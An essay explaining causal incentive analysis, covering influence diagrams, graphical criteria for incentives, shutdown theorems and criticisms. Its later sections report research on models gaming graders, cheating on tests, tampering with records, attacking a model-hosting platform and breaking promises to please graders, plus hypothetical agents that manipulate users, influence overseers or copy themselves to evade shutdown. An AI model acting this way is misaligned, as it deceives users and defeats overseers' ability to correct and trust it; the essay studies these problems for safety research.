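# Causal incentive analysis as a practical alignment research program: track record and criticisms

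## What causal incentive analysis is and what it set out to do

Causal incentive analysis is a method for predicting how an AI system will tend to behave from the causal structure of its situation. The analyst draws a graph of the system, its objective and the relevant parts of its environment. The arrows show what the system could benefit from knowing and what it could benefit from influencing. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have developed the method since 2019 in the hope of making AI systems safer and fairer.

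The method is attractive partly because it needs no access to a system's internal workings. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) claim only an imperfect prediction, which depends on the agent (the system that chooses actions to pursue an objective) being "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

### From causal graphs to influence diagrams

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A influences B when the other variables stay fixed. In *Causality*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in explaining cause through intervention: A causes B if setting A to a new value would change B. Observation alone does not settle this. If people with strong political opinions click on more posts, hardening someone's opinions might raise their clicks, or it might have no effect because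 having more spare time leads to both strong opinions and more clicks.

A counterfactual is about a particular case. Suppose a user saw a political post and clicked on it. Would she have clicked if the post had been apolitical? To answer, one works out what the background facts must have been (her mood, her free evening), holds them fixed, replaces the post with an apolitical one, and recomputes the other variables. Besides the graph, this requires an equation for each variable that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from the background factors.

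Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on an objective. In a causal influence diagram (CID), every arrow represents a causal relationship. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximise the sum of the utility nodes. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node also means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides.

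One of their examples is a hypothetical recommender that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks and can change the user's opinions on the way. The arrows run as follows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts to show
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts to show → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts to show → clicks

"Posts to show" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, without feeding her polarising material to make her clicks more predictable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described this danger in social media "filter bubbles".

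A structural causal influence model adds equations to the diagram. The equations cover every variable except the decision, which the agent sets by adopting a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields higher expected utility. The definitions of incentives all refer to optimal policies.

### Three incentives, applied to the recommender

A variable has value of information if the agent's best attainable utility is higher in a version of the model where it observes the variable before deciding than in one where it does not. The recommender could gain from seeing the user's original opinions directly, because they affect her influenced opinions and therefore what she clicks on. Its model of her original opinions also has value of information, but only if the recommender cannot see the opinions themselves. The concept does not apply to the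 influenced opinions, because they form only after the recommender has chosen the posts.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on it, so that changing the variable while keeping the policy fixed would change the decision in at least some circumstances. This requires a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision, and the last arrow must carry information worth using. In the recommender, different original opinions would produce a different model and so different posts. Without the model, the original opinions would still have value of information, but they could not have a response incentive because no chain of arrows would lead from them to the decision.

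Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. It is fine for a recommender to respond to its user's opinions, since that is what personalisation means. Everitt and colleagues would like an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, but they regard one on an applicant's race or gender as a possible cause for concern.

The instrumental control incentive is the concept most relevant to concerns about manipulation. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can influence the variable and gains utility by doing so. The group's first definition ignored whether the agent could influence the variable. Under that definition, as Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. The broader concept is now called "value of control", and it covers anything the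 agent would benefit from setting if it could.

To state the narrower definition, let X be the variable, U the agent's total utility and o what the agent observes before it decides. Write X_d for the value that X would have had if the agent had made some other decision d. Write U(X_d) for the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation o and some alternative decision d for which

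E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E stands for expected value. Put in words, expected utility changes when X takes the value it would have had under another decision.

An example with invented figures shows how this works. The recommender can show moderate posts or polarising ones. Polarising posts harden the user's opinions, and moderate posts leave them moderate. While her opinions are moderate, she clicks on 30 per cent of moderate posts and 20 per cent of polarising ones. Once they harden, she clicks on 50 per cent of polarising posts. The policy that gets the most clicks is therefore to show polarising posts, because the click rate is 50 per cent once her opinions have hardened, compared with 30 per cent if the recommender shows only moderate posts.

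If the user saw the polarising posts but held the opinions she would have had after moderate posts, the click rate would drop from 50 to 20 per cent, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. A designer would care because the recommender chooses polarising posts only for their effect on her opinions. If posts could not affect her opinions, moderate posts would be the better choice, with a click rate of 30 per cent rather than 20.

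In a 2023 post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that acts through every other route. If the first copy affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

The method is appealing in practice because it often works without numbers like these, which are seldom available. For a diagram with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This test, called a graphical criterion, uses only the arrows. In the recommender, a directed path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on both the influenced opinions and the clicks. There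 can be no such incentive on the original opinions or the system's model of them, because no arrow leads from the posts to either.

The criterion establishes only that an incentive is possible. Whether one exists depends on the actual click rates; if polarising posts did not change anyone's opinions, there would be none. The concept also excludes side effects. If the posts kept the user awake at night but her lack of sleep did not affect her clicks, there would be no instrumental control incentive on her sleep.

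The criterion also suggests where to intervene. The problematic path has two links, from posts to the user's opinions and from her opinions to her clicks. Carey and colleagues think a designer can do little about the first link, so they cut the second by changing the objective. In their redesign, the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks. Changing her opinions then doesn't affect the recommender's score. It still scores higher by picking posts that she would like, because those have high predicted clicks.

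The repair works only if the predictor does not learn the effect of earlier posts on the user. The inventors of the repair therefore suggest training the predictor on users who have each seen only one post, or building in the assumption that posts do not affect one another. They also warn about proxies, which are other variables correlated with the user's opinions. If the agent still has an incentive to control a proxy, it may make the same choices as before, even though the diagram shows no incentive to control opinions. Later work on path-specific objectives, which reward an action only for its effects along permitted causal paths, takes up the same idea.

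### How the programme developed

Tom Everitt of DeepMind presented the approach in a January 2019 talk at Cambridge, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*. He argued that understanding the incentives of machine learning systems would matter more as the systems grew more capable. Two DeepMind papers from that year laid the groundwork.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) built on earlier work on influence diagrams to give graphical tests for what an agent would benefit from observing and from controlling. One application was to a question-answering system that earns reward when its predictions come true. If investors trust the system, a forecast that a company will go bankrupt may itself bankrupt the company, so the diagram contains a path from the answer through the state of the world to the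 reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drew the main proposals at the time for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks) in one notation, so that readers could compare their assumptions.

The Causal Incentives Working Group followed in late 2020. According to an announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Everitt and FHI's Ryan Carey founded the group, and other researchers from Oxford and Toronto took part. By July 2023, the slides for the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed thirteen members at seven institutions.

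In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues published *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which summarised two years of the group's papers and introduced PyCID, a software library for building and analysing the diagrams. It also explained changes in terminology that can confuse readers of the early work. "Observation incentive" had become value of information, "intervention incentive" had become value of control, and "control incentive" had become instrumental control incentive.

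In 2023, the Causal Incentives Working Group widened the scope well beyond reading incentives off a diagram. Its series of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, presents causality as a basis for understanding agency, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's openness to correction) as well as incentives. In the opening post, *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say they hope to build a theory of agency that would cover how agents arise, how to recognise them and how people might lose their own agency to machines.

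### What the researchers hoped to achieve

The researchers have said from the start that they want to influence how people build AI systems. Everitt and colleagues presented their method in their first 2019 paper as a way to "identify algorithms with problematic incentives and help in designing algorithms with better incentives". The Causal Incentives Working Group says on its website that it studies agents and their incentives "to design safe and fair AI algorithms". Everitt and colleagues wrote in their 2023 introduction that the research may also help regulators judge what should count as sufficient evidence that a system is safe.

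The program also has a more modest aim, to help people think and talk clearly. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues hope for clearer reasoning and communication, and for a cumulative understanding of how to design powerful systems. Everitt (2022), in the abstract of a talk, calls causality a "useful formal framework for reasoning about AI risk". In a reply to a reader under *Causality*, a member of the group writes that they mostly use causality as a "descriptive language" for AI systems and their properties.

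The two aims are compatible but call for different evidence. A diagram that clears up a confusion among researchers serves the second aim even if no engineer ever acts on it. The first aim is harder to meet, and it is the one that bears on whether causal incentive analysis works as a practical alignment programme.

A reasonable standard for practical success is that a designer changes a system because of the analysis, and the system then behaves better than it would have otherwise. For the recommender, a company would have to replace actual clicks with predicted clicks because someone had drawn the diagram and found the path through users' opinions. It would then have to find that users' opinions shifted less than under the old objective, and that the posts were still worth reading. Deleting an arrow from the diagram does not establish this, since the real predictor may have learned the effect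 that the new diagram leaves out.

The "because" rules out many remedies that were found without the analysis. For the question-answering system, Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, in which a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they read it, the reward is zero whatever happens. If they don't, the system earns reward for accuracy. The diagrams show that this works because the system has no means of influencing the world whenever it has something to gain from doing so, but Armstrong already had the remedy. In their progress report, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also first found several fixes for reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward, without formal causal analysis.

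Explanations of this kind can still be useful, because a designer who understands why a fix works can more easily adapt it to a new system. They become practical successes in the stricter sense once someone does this and the new system behaves better as a result. The analysis would also deserve little credit for a change the company would have made anyway, for example because its engineers already disliked clickbait.

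## What the theorems prove and what they assume about agents

A company that replaced actual clicks with predicted clicks because of a causal diagram would be relying on a theorem about instrumental control incentives. The theorem says that an agent has no such incentive over a variable if no causal path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to its utility. The proof is sound, but its usefulness to a designer depends on what "no incentive" means in practice and how closely a trained system resembles the optimal agent in the theory.

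### What the arrows alone can settle

An incentive can depend on numbers that the arrows don't show, so Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it. A graphical criterion is sound if it rules out the incentive only in diagrams that don't admit it, and complete if it rules out the incentive in all such diagrams. No other test based only on the arrows can do better than a criterion that is both sound and complete.

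A pass is therefore much more informative than a failure, since it rules out the incentive whatever the click rates turn out to be. In the completeness proof for the instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues take any path from the decision through a variable to a utility node and construct a model in which the incentive appears. They choose the model's equations to produce the incentive, so the proof doesn't show how likely it is in a real recommender.

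Completeness can be hard to prove, for example for value of information. Suppose people click more on rainy days, by the same amount whatever posts they see. The weather then helps to predict clicks but not to choose posts, because it never changes which post is best. Showing that a variable and the utility are statistically dependent is therefore not enough to show that the variable has value of information.

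The criterion for value of information uses d-separation, a rule for telling from the arrows whether one variable can carry information about another when certain other variables are known. The analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable can have value of information if and only if it is then not d-separated from the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Earlier researchers had proved soundness. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but according to Everitt and colleagues they showed only that the utility depends on the variable, which is the gap in the weather example. Everitt and colleagues completed the proof by constructing models in which the observation changes the best decision. Elias Bareinboim and his co-authors independently reached the same result in two 2020 papers.

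Everitt and colleagues also proved complete criteria for response incentives and value of control. For both, the analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations the criterion shows to be useless. A response incentive on a variable is then possible if and only if a directed path still runs from the variable to the decision, and value of control is possible if and only if one still runs from the variable to a utility node.

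Their example is a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The arrows run as follows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Gender has no bearing on grades in this example, so the analyst deletes the arrow from gender. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some applicants' predicted grades would change if their race were different.

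One possible remedy is to stop the predictor from seeing the high school. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, which it lacked when the high school already told the predictor everything that race could reveal about grades. If some other input correlates with race, the predictor will benefit from using that input. A designer who checked only for response incentives would miss this.

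"No incentive" also means different things for different concepts. Everitt and colleagues show that gender has no response incentive by showing that at least one optimal policy does not depend on it, so a trained predictor that receives gender as an input could still use it. The result for instrumental control is stronger because it holds for any policy, optimal or not. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, the agent cannot raise its score by changing that variable. The result is therefore useful even for a badly trained system, although the system may still change the variable as a side effect.

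### More than one decision

All these criteria are for diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is enough for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and for simple recommendation problems. A single decision can also represent an agent that acts over many steps if the analyst treats the choice of an entire policy as one decision. But the diagram then no longer shows what the agent knows at each step, so the analyst cannot work out what the agent would gain from an extra observation halfway through.

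*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the result on value of information to several decisions. It assumes solubility, which means roughly that the agent remembers whatever still matters from earlier steps. The analyst can then work out the best policy for one decision at a time.

A recommender that forgets what it has seen shows what goes wrong without this condition. Suppose it sees a user's language and chooses a greeting, then chooses an article when it can see only the greeting. The user clicks if the article is in her language, regardless of the greeting. The system can still do well by using the greeting as a code, with "hello" for English speakers and "good day" for French speakers. But seeing the language helps only if the greeting policy encodes it and the article policy decodes it, so neither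 policy can be worked out on its own. If the system could still see the language when it chose the article, the problem would be soluble.

Teams of agents that pass short summaries to one another have the same structure, as do agents that work from incomplete notes. Nobody has proved a complete criterion for these cases. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes a partial result from work with Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans. They proved that in many of the diagrams where the strongest existing test fails to show that an observation is worthless, the observation can be valuable. Other diagrams remain undecided, and the test may fail there even though the observation is worthless under every possible set of equations.

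### A guarantee for shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) used the diagrams to prove theorems about what an AI system and its overseer must do for a shutdown button to keep the overseer safe, rather than to look for incentives. They studied shutdown games, a family of diagrams in which an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then complies or carries on.

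Carey describes several ways for the button to fail. The agent might ignore the request, or influence the human so that she never makes it. It might also shut down as instructed after making copies of itself that continue to act. The theorem has a condition to deal with each of these dangers:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the overseer asks it to.
- Caution: the agent acts in such a way that shutting it down would not leave the overseer worse off.
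- Vigilance: the overseer requests shutdown whenever she would otherwise expect to be harmed.

Obedience, caution and vigilance together guarantee that the agent does not harm the overseer, where harm means an expected outcome worse than a neutral baseline. If the overseer requests shutdown, obedience ensures that the agent stops, and caution ensures that stopping is safe. If she makes no request, vigilance implies that letting the agent continue was not expected to harm her.

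A designer has a better chance of securing obedience than caution or vigilance. Obedience is a visible response to a clear instruction, so engineers can train for it, test it and sometimes enforce it by cutting the power. Caution is also a property of the agent, but to verify it a designer must know what processes the agent has started and which of their consequences would be harmful, which is close to the problem the shutdown button was meant to avoid. Vigilance is a property of the overseer. A designer can give her good records and enough time to read them, but cannot guarantee that she will recognise danger, especially if the agent knows more than she does.

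Carey and Everitt also examined algorithms that might meet the conditions, including "indifference" methods, which adjust the agent's utility so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown request. These methods try to remove the instrumental control incentive on the request. Such an agent has no reason to deceive the overseer to stay on, but it also has no reason to warn her of anything, so indifference does not make her vigilant.

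The guarantee does not require an optimal agent, because its conditions describe how the agent behaves, whatever its motives. The theorem is therefore most useful as a checklist of three things for a safety team to establish. The team has to find the evidence for each.

### Whether an incentive exists and how strong it is

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

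Suppose a recommender's utility is clicks plus k times an opinion effect, which is 1 if the user's opinions harden and 0 if they do not. Polarising posts always harden opinions, and moderate posts never do. Moderate posts bring 0.3 clicks on average, and polarising posts bring 0.2. The causal diagram has the same arrows for every k above zero.

| | k = 0.001 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of moderate posts | 0.300 | 0.300 |
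| Utility of polarising posts | 0.201 | 1000.200 |
| Best choice | moderate | polarising |
| Graphical verdict on opinions | control incentive possible | control incentive possible |

The diagram does not distinguish a recommender that would sacrifice almost anything to harden its users' opinions from one that leaves them alone. Neither does the full definition of an instrumental control incentive, even with all the numbers available. When k is 0.001, the best policy is to show moderate posts. If the user saw those posts but held the opinions that polarising posts would have given her, utility would rise from 0.300 to 0.301. Because the two values differ, the incentive is present by definition, although it has no effect on what the recommender does.

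A designer would probably want to know whether k is above 0.1, the point at which polarising posts become the better choice. The concept of intention comes closer to answering that question. According to Carey, an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence is the reason its policy is optimal. When k is 1000, the recommender polarises its users because of the opinion effect, and would switch to moderate posts without it. When k is 0.001, removing the effect changes nothing. The concept distinguishes the two recommenders, but applying it requires the numbers that the graphical method was meant to do without.

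Many things that a recommender affects, such as a user's mood, her sleep and what she tells her friends, will have some small influence on clicks. A careful analyst who drew an arrow for every such influence would find a possible control incentive on each of these variables, and could not tell from the diagram which to fix first.

The obvious measure of an incentive's strength is the gap between the two expected utilities in the definition. Everitt and colleagues note that this gap is what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen variable. It is a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines what happens after one decision with what would have happened after another. It is easy to calculate in the example with k, where the equations are known, but data from real users may never be enough to determine it.

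In another example with invented numbers, a recommender chooses between showing 100 users moderate or polarising posts. Moderate posts would leave 50 of them with hardened opinions, and polarising posts would leave all 100 that way. Users with hardened opinions always click on a polarising post, but 50 of the 100 would click on one even if an experimenter could keep everyone's opinions moderate. Moderate posts get 30 clicks whatever the users' opinions, so the recommender shows everyone polarising posts and gets 100 clicks.

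Suppose the users had seen the polarising posts but held the opinions that moderate posts would have left them with. The 50 with hardened opinions would click. The other 50 may be people who would click on a polarising post even with moderate opinions, in which case the total is still 100 and the recommender gained no clicks by changing opinions. If they are people who would not click, the total is 50, and half of the recommender's clicks came from changing opinions.

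Assigning posts at random, and even opinions if that were possible, would not show which is true. To find out, an experimenter would have to see what opinions a user holds after moderate posts, and also how the same user, with those opinions, reacts to polarising posts that have not yet changed them. In this example the data don't even show whether the incentive exists, since it is absent if the total is 100 and present if it is 50.

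Everitt and colleagues' models avoid the difficulty by assuming that the background factors behind different variables are independent. Under this assumption, half of the remaining 50 users would click, for a total of 75. But the assumption connects how a person's opinions respond to one kind of post with how she would react to another kind, and the experiments just described cannot confirm it.

A designer could approximate the answer to the cross-world question with an ordinary experiment. She could show users moderate posts for a month, then switch to polarising ones and count the clicks on the first day. The estimate is accurate only if the first day's posts do not themselves harden opinions, and if a sudden switch affects clicks no differently from a steady supply.

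### The optimal agent and its known goal

The definitions also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which training seldom produces. A recommender that has never shown a polarising post will not have learned that such posts increase its reward, however strong the incentive in the diagram. An optimal agent must act as if it understood its environment, and a separate set of theorems concerns how much of the environment's causal structure a capable agent has to learn.

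Imperfect training weakens a finding that an instrumental control incentive exists more than a finding that there is none. A mediocre agent may not exploit a path even when the diagram contains one. If there is no path, no agent can exploit it, however it was trained, provided the diagram is correct and the utility node represents what the agent pursues.

That last condition is harder to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that other researchers had rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right instead. An analyst who had drawn "coin" as the utility node would have predicted its behaviour correctly during training but incorrectly afterwards.

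The same problem could undo the repair to the recommender. The designers reward predicted clicks, and the diagram shows no path through the user's opinions. But if the network comes to pursue actual engagement during training, because predicted clicks and actual engagement nearly always go together, the correct diagram has actual engagement as its utility node. This restores the path through the user's opinions, and nobody would see the change by inspecting the objective the designers wrote.

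### Whether trained models pursue reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a general argument of this kind in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Turner argued that reward acts on the network from outside, strengthening whatever computations came before it. The resulting network may carry out those computations without having any concept of reward, much as a person can acquire a habit without aiming at whatever reinforced it. He concluded that trained networks will not, by default, come to value reward primarily or for its own sake. If he is right, it is a mistake to assume that the reward function belongs at the utility node.

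A defender of the diagrams can reply that they describe what training favours. If polarising posts bring more clicks, and the system sometimes shows them, training will make them more frequent whether or not the network represents clicks. An instrumental control incentive is then a pressure on the policy, and the agent need not have a matching motive. This fits how Everitt and colleagues present their method, as a way to predict the behaviour of systems trained to optimise an objective. It also explains why removing a path is worthwhile even if Turner is right, since training then no longer reinforces manipulation for its effect on the score.

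The reply works best while conditions resemble those of training. In a new situation, past training pressure no longer determines what a system does, and its behavior depends on what the network learned to pursue. Much of the concern about advanced AI involves such situations, for example when a system first has a real opportunity to avoid being shut down. In those cases, it matters whether trained models pursue reward.

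Recent evidence suggests that some of them do, at least when they expect their work to be graded. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and leads the Alignment Research Center, argued this in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Christiano's view as being that current training methods produce models that "want high scores". The models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

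Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano gave as one example a cybersecurity test in which AI agents cheated to get a good mark. They tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that OpenAI itself found the models had broken in to look for answers to a cybersecurity problem. It also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute saw attempts to cheat in every model it tested for such behaviour, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

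However, cheating does not show that a model is pursuing reward. If training has rewarded shortcuts, a model may take them out of something like habit, as Turner's account would predict. The same doubt applies to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an experiment with the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The researchers gave some versions of the model "character training" meant to instil good values. They then trained the models on coding tasks that could be cheated, and evaluated them on other coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the cheating. The result shows how readily training can instil cheating, but not what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

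Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They count a model as reward-seeking only if it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To test whether changing those beliefs changes the behaviour, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. A model that merely repeats behaviour it learned earlier should act much the same in both cases.

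They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model has promised something to a supervisor and must break the promise to complete the task. A late snapshot broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader.

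The researchers also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Training a model to exploit its tests may therefore make it more responsive to the supposed preferences of graders in general.

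This is much better evidence than a list of cheating incidents, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. The test resembles the definition of a response incentive, in which changing a variable changes the decision, and it also measures the size of the effect. It is a limited guide to deployed systems, because the o3 snapshots had received no safety training and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, perhaps by avoiding retraining. Turner's claim was about what networks primarily value for its own sake, so he could accept all these results. But they are strong evidence against the assumption that trained models have no interest in their graders.

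The results support the diagrams' assumption that a trained model can pursue something close to its training signal, but they also suggest that the utility node should represent the grader's judgement, which may differ from what the designers wanted. If human raters score a recommender's posts, a path runs from the posts through the raters' beliefs to the score, and the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on those beliefs. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues had already used this type of incentive to interpret Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate its overseer.

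The goal may also change with the setting. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on tasks that rewarded cheating. According to *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post about the study, the model had made no unauthorised cyberattacks before this training, and the researchers consider the training a plausible cause of such attacks. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Hacker-Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model outside hacking and grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that they would grade its response and made a grader clearly visible. A diagram with the grader's score as its only utility would therefore describe this model well in a graded task but badly in an ordinary conversation.

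It is also uncertain how far ahead a reward-seeking model looks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an interview with Wiblin that the natural prediction is that models will learn to seek short-term reward rather than form ambitious long-term goals. He said developers currently run reinforcement learning over a week at most. If he is right, the length of training episodes matters as much as the arrows in the causal diagram. A recommender trained on week-long episodes would gain little from hardening opinions that take months to change, even though the diagram still includes a path through those opinions.

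## How much must be known before the diagram can be drawn

The theorems apply to a finished causal diagram, which an analyst must first draw. To draw the one for the recommender, she must already believe that posts change users' opinions and that opinions change clicks. A sceptic could say that anyone who believes this has found the problem without the theorems. The criterion for an instrumental control incentive is that a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, and the analyst has already drawn that path herself.

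An analyst who knows less is in a worse position. If it has never occurred to her that posts might change opinions, she leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions, and the criterion rules out the incentive. A finding of "no incentive" is the most valuable result the method offers, but it depends on missing arrows, and each missing arrow is a strong claim that one variable has no direct influence on another, not even a weak one. Evidence that an influence exists is usually easier to find than evidence that there is none.

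The objection is weaker where the consequences of the arrows are harder to see. If a university hides applicants' high schools from its grade predictor, race becomes useful for predicting grades, and a designer could draw every arrow correctly without noticing this. However, checking the criterion most relevant to manipulation only requires following arrows from the decision to the utility. This adds little to what the analyst already knew in a diagram with five nodes, though it might add more in one with fifty nodes built by several teams.

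Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, who helped develop the method, acknowledge in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that their mistakes can carry over into the safety analysis. A usable diagram needs the right variables, arrows and utility node, and an error in any one of these can lead an analyst to the wrong verdict.

### Variables, arrows and utility nodes

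What counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. None of these models is unreasonable, but they identify different agents or goals.

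Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables, but their algorithms do not choose them. One of their rules is that it must be clear how to measure and set each variable, since otherwise its causal relationships are ill-defined. They give users' preferences as a good example of a variable to include when modeling a recommender system. Yet a company has no direct way to set a user's political opinions, and it would have difficulty even estimating what they were before she saw any posts.

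An appendix to Carey's thesis shows how much can depend on a single arrow. An agent chooses D, which is either 0 or 1, and another variable, W, always equals D. The agent's utility is U = W + D in one model and U = 2D in the other.

| | Utility if D = 0 | Utility if D = 1 | Utility if D = 1 and someone holds W at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = W + D | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| U = 2D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent chooses D = 1 in both models, and any policy produces the same values of D, W and U in both, so watching the agent for longer would not distinguish them. But W affects utility only in the model where U = W + D, so only that model has an instrumental control incentive on W. Carey points out that older definitions of a causal influence diagram would accept either model of the same situation. To tell the models apart, someone has to hold W at 0 while the agent chooses 1, as in the last column.

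In the recommender, D = 1 could stand for showing polarising posts and W = 1 for hardened opinions. The company's logs would look the same whether polarising posts attract all their clicks directly or attract half of them by hardening opinions. Real logs are less uniform, because some users stay moderate whatever they see. But those users may differ from the rest in other ways that affect clicks, such as spare time, so comparing the two groups would not show which explanation is right either.

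Carey's companion example concerns the direction of an arrow. Two variables, Y and W, always have the same value, and W affects the agent's utility. Y can have a response incentive if it causes W, but not if W causes Y. Again, the data are the same in both cases, whatever the policy.

The utility node can mislead even when an engineer knows exactly how a system works. In actor-critic training, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues report an objection that Paul Christiano made privately in 2019. A diagram that seems reasonable treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to that utility, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive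 on either, even though the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues agree that the verdict would be wrong. In their corrected diagram, the actor and the critic are two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent criteria do not apply. They say this case would require developing an incentive concept for several agents. A coarser diagram, which treats the whole system as one agent, gives the expected answer. But an analyst who did not already suspect that answer would have little reason to choose the coarser diagram over the misleading one.

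### Why few experiments followed

Carey asks in his thesis why only a handful of researchers have tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. One possible reason he gives is that designers seldom know enough about the causal structure to apply the graphical criteria.

He doesn't think designers always need a complete causal model. Suppose a recommender has learned to manipulate its users' preferences, and its designers want to train it with a path-specific objective, which would give it no credit for clicks gained through manipulation. If they had the system's own causal model of the manipulation, they could tell it to ignore that effect. Or they could find out how preferences develop without a recommender's interference, and train the system to cater to the preferences that result. But most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users may be expensive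 to collect.

This point is more damaging than the sceptic's charge of circularity. A company may be fairly sure that its posts affect opinions and still be unable to act on the diagram, because the repair requires knowing how large the effect is or what would have happened without it. The diagram shows that this information is needed, but the company has to get it elsewhere.

### Finding agents by experiment

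One response is to replace the analyst's judgement with experiments. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its behaviour differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

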